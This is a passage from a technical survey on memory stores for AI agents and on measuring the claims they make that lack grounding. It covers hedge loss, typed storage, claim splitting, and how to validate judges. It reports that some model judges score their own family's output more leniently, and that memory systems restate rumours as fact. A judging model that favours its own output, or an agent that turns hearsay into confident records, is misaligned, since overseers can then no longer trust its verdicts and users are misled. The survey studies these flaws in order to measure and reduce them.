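Even with the obligations listed, the models accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported records. If a store accepted all 391 records, 20% of them would be unsupported. Checking every record with the obligations listed would lower that share to about 13.5% with Gemma and 18.5% with Llama, a small improvement for the work involved.

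Gemma and Llama accepted more unsupported records when given more history, perhaps because it supplied more facts that seemed to fit. In a controlled test, Qwen accepted 65% to 88% of unsupported records, depending on the method, when the conversation contained facts that seemed to support them. When Liu and Zhao replaced those facts with irrelevant text of the same length, Qwen accepted at most 10%. The models could detect missing evidence, but they often failed to detect that the facts they found were unconnected.

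Longer checklists caused the opposite mistake of rejecting good records, because a record passes only if every item passes. Liu and Zhao added four true statements to the checklists of supported records. Acceptance hardly changed for Qwen, but it fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama. The added statements came from other records of the same conversation while the evidence stayed the same, so some rejections may have been reasonable if the passages shown did not cover those statements. Still, a designer should list only what the record itself asserts.

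Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate of later answers by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing a memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed that memory. An assistant that lacks a record can at least reply that the store has no answer, but one with a distorted record can give a false answer that passes the release gate.

Errors also accumulate when an agent keeps rewriting its records. With Gemma, the share of records with a changed time rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round of rewriting, and the share that confused planned, uncertain and completed events rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both shares exceeded 90%. The set of records also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

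### Losing the hedge and the source

An agent can make a record unsupported just by deleting words. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) describes an agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and saves a flat statement that Alice is now an administrator. Kwon argues that the agent hallucinated nothing, because it kept the claim itself. But the remark does not entail the record, since the person who made it might have been wrong. This kind of loss made up 55% of the bad memory writes from conversations containing hearsay, but only 7% of those from business email.

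Dropping hedges from a stored record changes how agents act on it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a note about the access rights of Alice, who was not an administrator, and asked them to decide on her requests. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", the rate was between 0% and 40%. Most models, though, treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned hedged remarks into confident facts in every trial, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

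A program can compare a new record with its source and flag lost words, but some kinds of words are easier to list than others. In text that Kwon had not used for tuning, a word list found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. English has many more ways to express "I heard this from someone" than to express "not". Adding forty phrases to the list raised its detection rate from 25% to 92% on the examples the phrases came from, but the longer list caught only 14% of a new set. A language model asked whether a sentence contained a hedge or an attribution found more than the list did, by 17 percentage points for hedges and 15 for attributions.

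It may be easier to write the source and certainty in a form that survives. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms with the same content. For the colleague's remark about Ortiz, the two forms would look like this:

| Form | Note before compression |
|---|---|
| Bracketed aside | Dana Ortiz received a promotion (per a colleague; unconfirmed) |
| Labelled fields | Dana Ortiz received a promotion / SOURCE: a colleague / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed |

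A model then compressed each note together with seven others, to a total of either 25 or 12 words. The same model read the result, without being told the note's original form, and judged whether the claim appeared as fact, appeared with a qualification, or was missing. Each model thus judged its own output, but Kwon also labelled 50 results by hand and agreed with the model on 86% of them. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30.3% of the trials with labelled fields and 14.4% of those with asides. Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku, and labelled fields again had an advantage of about 15 percentage points.

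The survival rates are low partly because the compressor often dropped the whole claim, which reduces coverage but creates no false record. The more important problem here is that it sometimes restated a rumour as plain fact. With Haiku and the 25-word limit, this happened in 28% of the trials with asides and 11% of those with fields.

The labels helped both models, but lengthening the aside with irrelevant text helped neither. Fields did worse on some claims with conflicting sources, because one slot had to hold two accounts. The evidence is limited because Kwon wrote all the claims and tested two models from one company, and the advantage was small when the word limit was looser. A program can easily check that the fields are present, but to check whether "CERTAINTY: asserted" is wrong, it must recognise a hedge in the source.

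### Typed records checked on writing

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) describes xmemory, a system that stores all of its memory as fields. A schema lists the kinds of record, their fields and the values allowed. Suppose a user explains that the team tried the database Postgres, found it too slow, and switched to Redis for the session store. A text memory would save the passage, and a later search for the current database might return Postgres. With a schema, the system saves Redis as "active" and Postgres as "rejected", so it can answer the same question by looking up which database is active.

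Xmemory first determines whether the text describes a given kind of object, then which fields the text covers, and then their values. It checks each result and retries only the part that failed. If no value is available, it can explicitly mark the field as unknown, for example when nobody has given a reason for Ortiz's transfer.

Retries matter because a record is usable only if all its required fields are right. If a model gets each of 20 fields right with probability 0.97, the whole record is right with probability

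$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

A second attempt at every wrong field would raise this to $(1 - 0.03^2)^{20} \approx 0.98$. That figure assumes that the checks catch every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first. A format check would not catch a false promotion date that is correctly formatted.

In a test on insurance documents, xmemory got every field right for 62.7% of documents with a language-model judge and 50.0% without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every field right for 61.7% in a single pass. The gap between 62.7% and 61.7% is within the variation between runs, so these results give little evidence that extracting in stages beats the best single-pass model.

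The results for the complete memory system are much stronger. Petrov and colleagues tested it on records about companies, students, patients and financial accounts, with changes such as promotions, deletions and a renamed company. Xmemory's $F_1$ for the facts in its answers was 97.10%. Four rival products, one of them in two versions, scored between 80.16% and 87.24%. On questions about current state, xmemory gave one wrong fact and missed five, while the best rival gave 12 wrong facts and missed 17.

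Petrov and colleagues designed both xmemory and this test, whose facts fit neatly into fields. They did not include plain search over the original text. The result is good evidence for typed storage when an operator knows in advance which facts matter and expects them to change, but weaker evidence for it in open-ended conversation, where someone may later ask about a detail that no field covers.

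Typed storage also uses more tokens per write. Petrov and colleagues assume, but did not measure, that xmemory uses 10 units of tokens per write and 1 per read, against 3 and 6 for a text memory. At ten reads per write, the text memory would use about three times as many tokens as xmemory. Below an average of 1.4 reads per write, xmemory would use more.

MemGuard, built by Ha and colleagues, uses types for a different purpose. It stores lasting facts, single events and rules for behaviour separately, so that a friend's good experience with ibuprofen does not override a warning that the drug can trigger asthma symptoms. On HaluMem, 89.5% of its extracted memories were accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best competing system. However, MemGuard used a different model and judge from the other systems. With their settings, on a fifth of the data, it scored 74.5%, which cut its lead by about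 half.

Adding ten entries to MemGuard took 17.8 seconds on average, while the rivals' reported times were all under 1.5 seconds. The rivals' times may leave out background work, since Petrov and colleagues sometimes had to wait minutes before a rival product could reliably return new data. On one benchmark, separating the types by itself lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%. Accuracy rose to 79.4% only after MemGuard also chose which types to search and followed links between them.

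### Keeping the raw conversation

The simplest way to avoid introducing errors when storing a conversation is to save its original wording in short passages and search those. If a colleague said "I think", the passage keeps those words, and a careful judge can see that the remark supports only a claim about what the colleague believed.

To measure what extraction loses, An changed only the form of the stored records and kept the search program, the answering model and the judge the same. One store held raw passages, another held items that a model had extracted and labeled by type, such as decision, event or reminder, and a third held both.

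| Stored form | Correct on LoCoMo | Correct on LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted items | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 64.6% |

The small differences between raw passages and both forms together were not statistically significant. The loss came mainly from replacing the original text. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) makes the same point about extracted facts, which are easier to find but omit detail that is permanently lost if the system discards the dialogue.

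Zhou and colleagues found that none of their six memory systems beat the best search over raw history. On LongMemEval-S, the best search over raw history scored 78.0% and the best memory system 64.0%. On a second benchmark, BEAM-100K, the scores were closer, at 56.2% and 53.9%. When they gave the answering model exactly the right material from each BEAM store, four of the six systems still scored well below raw history, so those systems had lost information when they wrote the records. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) also argues that simple search over raw history is stronger than researchers had assumed.

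Search quality makes a large difference. With a weaker search program, raw history scored 63.2% on LongMemEval-S, slightly below the best memory system. A product that beats a weak search over raw text may therefore have gained nothing from its extraction. Extraction is also slow. On LongMemEval-S, the six systems took between 6 minutes and more than 3.5 hours to process one conversation, while raw history needed no language model at this stage.

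These results are consistent with xmemory's. When An planted facts that each matched one type of extracted item, the extracted store passed 81.0% of questions that combined several facts, and raw passages in the same system passed about 25%. The tests by Petrov and colleagues are closer to this case than to ordinary conversation.

Raw passages cost more to read. An's raw store cost 65% more per question than the extracted one, though the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $12.50 and $11.90. Raw passages also often lead the model to answer when it should decline, which is a more serious problem for an operator who wants only supported claims. On 446 LoCoMo questions with no valid answer, the system declined 6.5% of the time with raw passages and 15.0% with extracted items. Zhou and colleagues also found the best memory system declined correctly more often than the best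 raw-history search on both of their benchmarks.

Keeping both raw passages and extracted items did not solve this. In a later run, An's system declined 7.0% of the unanswerable questions with both, 4.7% with raw passages alone and 10.3% with extracted items alone. The release gate is still necessary, but a store with both forms gives it better evidence. The gate can use a typed record to find the relevant conversation, then compare the claim with the original words. For the claim that Ortiz received a promotion, it would find "I think Dana got a promotion" and reject the claim, even if the typed record had omitted "I think".

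## How are ungrounded claims counted?

Even with an accurate store and a release gate, an operator needs to know how many ungrounded claims reach users. To measure this, an evaluator, which can be a person or a program, splits the output into claims, restores any context they lost in the split, and drops text that nobody can check. The evaluator then finds the relevant records, gives each claim a verdict, and calculates a rate from the verdicts. Every step involves a choice, so two careful evaluators can report different rates for the same output.

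Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this kind of measurement in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. Because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each give one piece of information. Other freelancers labelled each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the average support precision, which for an answer $y$ is

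$$P(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the store supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

The rate of ungrounded claims is $1 - P$. $P$ was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it was asked about became more obscure. Human scoring cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, which came within two percentage points of the human scores.

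### Splitting the text

Programs can extract different numbers of claims from the same text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a text that places France in Europe and then states its population as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. The earlier method VeriScore extracts two claims, one per sentence. RefChecker, also an earlier method, extracts four because it separates the population, the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, support precision is 50% with VeriScore and 75% with RefChecker.

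Repeated claims also change the rate. From a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians, a program may extract one claim for each trophy and two identical claims that he played for the club. If only the claim about the club lacks support, precision is 50% (2 of 4) with the duplicate and 67% (2 of 3) without it.

These differences affect the level of the score more than the ranking. Liu and colleagues compared the three methods with human scores for 157 biographies, using five models to run them. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91, but the score for a single biography was off by 8 to 10 percentage points on average.

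The rule for splitting an answer into claims can vary even within one benchmark. *MedSNIP* (2026) counts a sentence that lists three side effects of a drug as three claims in an answer to a consumer, but normally as one in an answer about a clinical case.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting a statement into claims has no natural stopping point. The statement that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, but a program could go on to extract "California exists". Trivial claims like this are nearly always supported, so they raise precision without making the output more reliable. For example, if two of an output's six claims are supported, adding four supported trivial claims raises its precision from 33% to 60%.

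### Errors made by the extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson also built an extraction method, Claimify. A language model first cuts each sentence down to its checkable content. It then looks for ambiguity, such as an unexplained "they" or "next year", and either resolves it from the context or sets the sentence aside. Finally, it splits each remaining sentence into claims.

"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims" compares Claimify with three earlier methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. In the table, "entailed" is the share of extracted claims that follow from the answer they came from. The last two columns give the share of checkable details that the claims captured and the share of uncheckable details they left out.

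| Method | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

About one in nine of the claims DnD extracted did not follow from the answer, so a judge could count errors the model never made. VeriScore rarely had this problem, but it missed 44% of the checkable details, and any ungrounded ones among them would go uncounted. Claimify had the best balance, but its own authors ran the test on a single dataset, and GPT-4o did most of the checking.

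Evaluators may choose an extractor that misses claims because it is cheaper. *Peerify* (2026) compares a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5-mini for a benchmark on peer reviews. The small model had an $F_1$ of 0.707 for finding claims, compared with 0.915 for the larger model. Together with its precision of 0.889, the small model's $F_1$ implies that it found only about three in five of the claims. The benchmark uses the small model partly because extraction requires so many calls that the larger model would be expensive.

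### Missing context and uncheckable text

A claim can follow from its source sentence and still get the wrong verdict because the extracted version leaves out context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of John Smith, who defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim says only that he supports government regulation, a search may find that he opposes it in health care, and the judge may reject a claim that was right in context.

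To test whether missing context changes the verdict on a claim, a model rewrote each claim with as much context as possible, and both versions were then judged against evidence found by search. The verdicts conflicted for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Claimify, one of the extraction methods, had only a small advantage. It can also overlook a missing date, because a sentence such as "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase.

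Claimify excluded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model, because it could not resolve an ambiguity in them. Excluding these sentences is reasonable when estimating an error rate, provided the evaluator reports how many were excluded. It would be a mistake in a release gate, because the user would still read them.

Min and colleagues kept irrelevant facts in the denominator, so these lowered the score just as unsupported facts did. Many came from PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the question. Without irrelevant facts, its score would rise from 71.5% to roughly 85%. The researchers left refusals out of the score. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, and scoring each refusal as zero would lower its result from 58.3% to 50.0%.

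### From records to a verdict

The evaluator next has to find the records relevant to each claim. As with a release gate, a supported claim looks ungrounded if the search misses its evidence, so it is worth searching again when the first search finds none. Whether a claim is then judged grounded depends on what counts as support.

Suppose the assistant makes the same six claims about Dana Ortiz as before, over several answers: that she transferred to Porto, can approve refunds, has no budget role, completed fire training, moved because of a promotion and works in Lisbon. A judge who requires each claim to restate a record accepts only the claim about the transfer, while one who allows inference also accepts the claim about fire training.

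Some published scoring rules are less strict. In *WINSYN*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested question-answering systems on simulated company email and published their judge prompts. Their faithfulness score gives half credit to a claim if the retrieved text has related evidence but doesn't fully confirm it. The promotion claim might earn half a point because record 2 confirms the move. Their soundness score compares an answer with a reference answer and subtracts only incorrect claims, so a claim the judge cannot verify doesn't lower the score. The table applies these ideas to the six claims and the four Ortiz records.

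| Scoring rule | Credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A claim must restate a record | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| A claim may follow from several records | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| The same, with half credit for the promotion | 2.5 of 6 | 42% |
| Only contradicted claims lose credit | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The last rule expresses the open-world rule as a score. An operator who applies the closed-world rule should use one of the first two. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is similarly strict. Its judge chooses among "supported", "irrelevant", "unverifiable" and "non-factual", and only "supported" earns credit.

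The *WINSYN* faithfulness prompt also has the judge mark common knowledge as supported, so a model can add facts from its weights without penalty.

Claims that are only partly supported can account for a large share of a score. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built QEMem, which turns an agent's memories into short evidence claims with citations. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge 288 of these claims against the cited text alone. Half of the claims came from QEMem running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and half from QEMem running on Opus 4.5.

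In this sample, the cited text fully or partly supported 97.2% of the Haiku claims and 98.6% of the Opus claims. But when Li and colleagues weighted the sample to represent all the evidence claims, they estimated that the text fully entailed only 59.6% of the Haiku claims and 67.0% of the Opus claims. Many of the partly supported claims got the central fact right but added a date or a name that the source did not establish. If partly supported claims received half credit, the sample would score about 77% for Haiku and 82% for Opus. Under the closed-world rule, the estimates for full entailment are the relevant ones, though each has a margin of error of about ten points.

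### From verdicts to a rate

Suppose one answer makes a single claim, which is supported, and another makes nine, of which six are supported. Average precision per answer is 83%, but precision across all ten claims is 70%. Half the answers contain an ungrounded claim. All three figures are correct, but they measure different risks.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, reports two measures. Hallucination frequency is the share of runs with at least one error, so a run with ten kinds of error counts the same as a run with one. Hallucination density is the number of kinds of error in a run divided by the number of kinds that could have occurred.

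Scoring each answer as a whole, as the FACTS leaderboard does, penalises systems that write more. Li and colleagues also checked the outputs of QEMem and three other memory systems on 240 questions. Each output contained some reasoning and a final answer. They measured how often every claim had support, first in the whole output and then in the final answer alone.

| System | Claims per output | Claims supported | Whole output fully supported | Final answer fully supported |
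|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 2.38 | 93.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| QEMem | 2.73 | 89.6% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| MemR³ | 5.75 | 92.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| NEMORI | 4.90 | 91.2% | 62.2% | 76.7% |

QEMem's share of fully supported outputs was 15.5 points higher than NEMORI's, even though a slightly smaller share of its individual claims had support. Output length explains most of the gap. If errors were independent, an output with 4.9 claims, each supported 91.2% of the time, would be fully supported about 64% of the time, which is close to NEMORI's measured result. On final answers alone, the differences among the four systems were not statistically significant. An operator should count the claims in whatever the user will see, including the reasoning if the interface shows it.

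Some hallucination rates count responses, not claims. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agent memory in health care, defines its hallucination rate as the share of incorrect responses in which the model answered instead of declining. On a thousand questions, a system that declined none and got two wrong would have a rate of 100%, while one that got 250 wrong and declined another 250 would have a rate of 50%.

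The formula for the hallucination rate matters less for some tasks. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) measures how often models invent or omit academic papers' authors, using three definitions of the rate. Ranking 9,108 papers by each definition gives nearly the same order. But an author list has obvious units, so evaluators don't have to agree on how to split it into claims, and the comparison did not vary what counts as support.

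### Coverage and F1

Support precision rewards an assistant for saying little. An answer that states only Ortiz's transfer has a precision of 100%, even if the user also asked whether she can approve refunds. Coverage measures what the answer leaves out. *LongRecall* (2025) defines it, under the name recall, as the share of a reference set of facts that one or more of the output's claims entail. With $F$ for the relevant stored facts,

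$$C(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } F \text{ that } y \text{ states correctly}}{\text{number of facts in } F} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

$F_1$ is high only if both precision and coverage are high. Suppose the relevant facts are that Ortiz joined Lisbon in March 2025, transferred to Porto in June 2026, may not approve refunds, and completed fire training in October 2026. With inference allowed, the two sets of claims score as follows.

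| Output | Support precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six claims | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The transfer alone | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

The two outputs have equal $F_1$ scores, although one has four ungrounded claims and the other has none. An operator who may release only supported claims should therefore set a minimum precision, then compare coverage among the systems that meet it.

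These formulas also treat all facts as equally important. For someone about to send Ortiz a refund request, the limit on her authority matters more than the date she joined. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a version of recall that accounts for the importance of each reference fact, but someone has to decide how important each fact is.

Measuring coverage also requires a complete list of relevant facts, which rarely exists for open-ended questions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses a domain that has one, Formula 1 motor racing. Code can use timing data to list the checkable facts behind a team's decision, such as the laps on which a driver stopped, the tyres fitted, and the finishing position. Six large models received the data and explained decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A language model then extracted the claims from these explanations, and code checked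 them against the data. The Portuguese results follow.

| Model | Support precision | Coverage | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

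The most precise model, grok-4.3, came last by $F_1$, and the least precise, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came first. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much, and grok-4.3 was last by only 0.009. The large difference is in coverage, which precision does not measure. Claude stated 84% of the relevant facts, and no other model stated more than 51%.

In English, grok-4.3 covered 84% of the facts and had the highest $F_1$ of the six models, 0.858, although a content filter had blocked about a third of its English inputs. The previous result therefore does not show that grok-4.3 always says too little.

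Telling models to state every fact did not reliably raise coverage. In English, average coverage for five of the models fell from 0.60 to 0.47 under such a prompt, and grok-4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Measurement errors can also cause drops like these. At one point in the study, failed calls to the claim extractor counted as zero, which lowered coverage and reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers.

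Santillana tested the scoring on text with known errors. Text from a template that stated only true facts scored a precision of 1.0, and a version with deliberate errors scored 0.593. Small models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on text from truthful templates, reached a precision of about 0.99 and coverage of about 0.97, well above every large model. But these models had learned to reproduce templates that already state the facts the test looks for, so an operator whose questions fit a template could use the template instead of a model. Santillana cautions that the real test would be text unlike the templates.

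Even in this domain, the count missed some ungrounded claims. One model, asked to explain how a driver held off a rival for two laps, named Verstappen as the teammate who benefited and mentioned a championship fight. Neither detail was in the data it received. The answer still had perfect precision because the extractor looked only for certain types of claim, such as pit laps and positions. A count restricted to offices and dates would likewise miss Ortiz's promotion.

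The gap between precision and coverage also appears in material more like a company's memory store. On the simulated email, Sutradhar and colleagues measured faithfulness of 0.88 to 0.93, even with the half credits, but the answers contained only 41% to 67% of the information in the reference answers. GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged these answers, so the faithfulness scores may be somewhat too high.

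### What a reported rate must state

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if the benchmarks count similar enough things in similar ways. In their example, a detector marks the erroneous stretch of text, and the same mark can score from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference annotations cover characters, words, names or whole sentences.

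Two rates of ungrounded claims are comparable only if both reports give the details below. The second column lists these details for the six Ortiz claims.

| Detail | Entry for the Ortiz claims |
|---|---|
| Questions and store | Questions about one employee on 1 December 2026, checked against four records |
| Text counted | Everything the user saw |
| Splitting rule | One claim per fact, with duplicates removed |
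| Text left out | None |
| Meaning of support | The claim follows from one or more records, with no half credit and no credit for common knowledge |
| Support precision | 2 of 6, pooled over all answers |
| Coverage | 2 of 4 listed facts |
| Refusals | None |
| Judge | One person, error rate not measured |

The last entry, checker error, can matter as much as the others. In one audit of medical answers, only 284 of 606 flagged instances were true hallucinations, and 235 were mistakes by the automated checker (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 2026).

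## How is a claim-level judge tested?

An audit of flagged claims, like the one on medical answers, reveals a judge's false alarms but not the ungrounded claims it missed. A test therefore starts with a random sample of claims from the system's real output, flagged or not, together with the records. At least two people label every claim without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels, and settle disagreements by a written rule. The judge then labels the same claims.

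Suppose people have labelled 3,000 claims made by the company's assistant. A confusion matrix is a table that compares their labels with the judge's verdicts.

| People's label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Supported | 140 | 2,660 | 2,800 |
| Total | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ungrounded claims that the judge flags, here 160 of 200, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes, here 2,660 of 2,800, or 0.95. A test needs both, because a judge that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a judge that passed everything would be right on 93% of the claims, close to this judge's 94%.

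### From the flagged rate to the true rate

In later months the operator has only the judge's verdicts. Let $f$ be the share of claims that the judge flags and $\pi$ the true share that are ungrounded. Flags come from ungrounded claims that the judge catches and from supported claims that it flags by mistake. With $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity,

$$f = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp) = \pi\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

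Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. That paper treats correct answers as the positive class, so its sensitivity is the specificity defined here, and vice versa.

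If the judge flags 10% of claims, the true rate is $(0.10 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.05/0.75$, or 6.7%. The flagged rate overstates the problem by half. The share of ungrounded claims among those that pass the gate is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1 - Se)}{1 - f} = \frac{0.067 \times 0.20}{0.90} \approx 1.5\%$$

which matches the 40 of 2,700 in the table.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose 300 of the 3,000 claims give a reason, as in "she moved because of a promotion", and the judge does poorly on those, though its specificity is 0.95 both for them and for the other 2,700.

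| Type of claim | Ungrounded | Of those, flagged | Sensitivity | Ungrounded share of passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason (300) | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 10.2% |
| All others (2,700) | 160 | 148 | 0.925 | 0.5% |
| Together (3,000) | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 1.5% |

The overall figures are the same as before, but one in ten of the reasons that reach the user is ungrounded. The judge flags 25 of the 300 reasons, or 8.3%, and correcting this rate with the average sensitivity makes it less accurate. The formula gives a true rate of 4.4% with the average sensitivity of 0.80, and 13.3% with the correct sensitivity for reasons, 0.30. A validation should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each type of claim, with the number of items used to calculate each figure.

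### How many labelled claims are enough?

Splitting a test by type leaves few items in each group. If a judge makes no errors on 20 items, its true error rate $e$ could still be as high as the value for which a clean run has a 5% chance:

$$(1 - e)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 14\%$$

To bring that limit down to 1%, the judge would need to make no errors on 299 items. If it catches 16 of 20 ungrounded claims, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 56% to 94%.

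When few claims are ungrounded, an error in specificity distorts the corrected rate more than an error in sensitivity. In the example, a specificity of 0.92 instead of 0.95 would lower the corrected rate from 6.7% to 2.8%, and 0.98 would raise it to 10.3%. Measuring specificity to within three points takes about 200 claims labelled as supported.

Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties in one formula. If the judge has labelled $n$ claims, and people have labelled $m_u$ ungrounded and $m_s$ supported ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

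$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_u} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

With a very large $n$ and labels for 100 ungrounded claims and 100 supported ones, the estimate is 6.7%, with a margin of about ±5.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues derive the best way to divide the labels, and using it here, with about 36 ungrounded claims and 164 supported ones, narrows the margin to ±4.3 points. But if people labelled 200 random claims and ignored the judge, the margin would be ±3.5 points.

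So for measuring one overall rate, using this judge is worse than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. None of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made directly from the labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge is still useful in a release gate, which needs a verdict on every claim, or when the same labels can be reused for many later batches.

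### Can the same labels serve for another model?

The correction stays valid when the share of ungrounded claims changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new model can change them. Suppose a second assistant has an ungrounded rate of 8%, but words its errors so plausibly that the judge catches only half of them. The judge would flag 8.6% of its claims. Correcting that rate with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the first assistant gives 4.8%, which makes the second assistant look better than the first when it is actually worse.

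*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows such a reversal with real data. Fiedler used one judge's measured error rates to compare two models on multiple-choice questions, and got a confidently negative estimate for a difference that was positive. He suggests checking the denominator of the correction, $Se + Sp - 1$, separately for each model. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and the smaller it is, the more it magnifies any calibration error. On biology questions, the denominator for Mistral Large as judge was 0.09 on one model's answers, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 on the other's.

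### Do judges favour their own family?

One reason for such differences is that some judges are lenient towards models related to them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families choose between answers from the same four families. The obvious measure of bias, a judge's support for its own family compared with its support for the others, mostly tracked answer quality. Qwen appeared biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

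Awuni and colleagues instead took each family's answers and compared the support from its own judge with the support from the other three. Support from the family's own judge was higher for all four families, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Text was also more predictable to judges from the same family, which statistically accounted for much of the effect.

A claim-level judge gives a verdict on one claim instead of choosing between answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on a task closer to this, using yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion, and divided the rate for its own output by the rate for the output of unrelated models. For GPT-5 on code, the ratio was 20, even though GPT-5 judged 97% of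 all the criteria correctly. One possible reason is that a model tends to write the kinds of bugs it can't detect.

Not all judges show this bias. On a test of following instructions, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of twelve judges. On medical answers, two Llama judges were harder on their own output than on others'. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that Llama 3 8B marked itself down, while GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked themselves up. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it, so using judges from two companies, as the FACTS leaderboard does, is only a partial remedy. The operator still has to label claims from each model that writes for users.

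### Are the labels right?

These calculations treat the human labels as correct. When ungrounded claims are rare, even small label errors can greatly distort a judge's measured sensitivity. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the supported claims and 2% of the ungrounded ones. Among the 3,000 claims, they mark 56 supported claims as ungrounded and 4 ungrounded claims as supported, which leaves 252 claims labeled ungrounded. A perfect judge would flag only 196 of those 252, so its measured sensitivity would be 78%.

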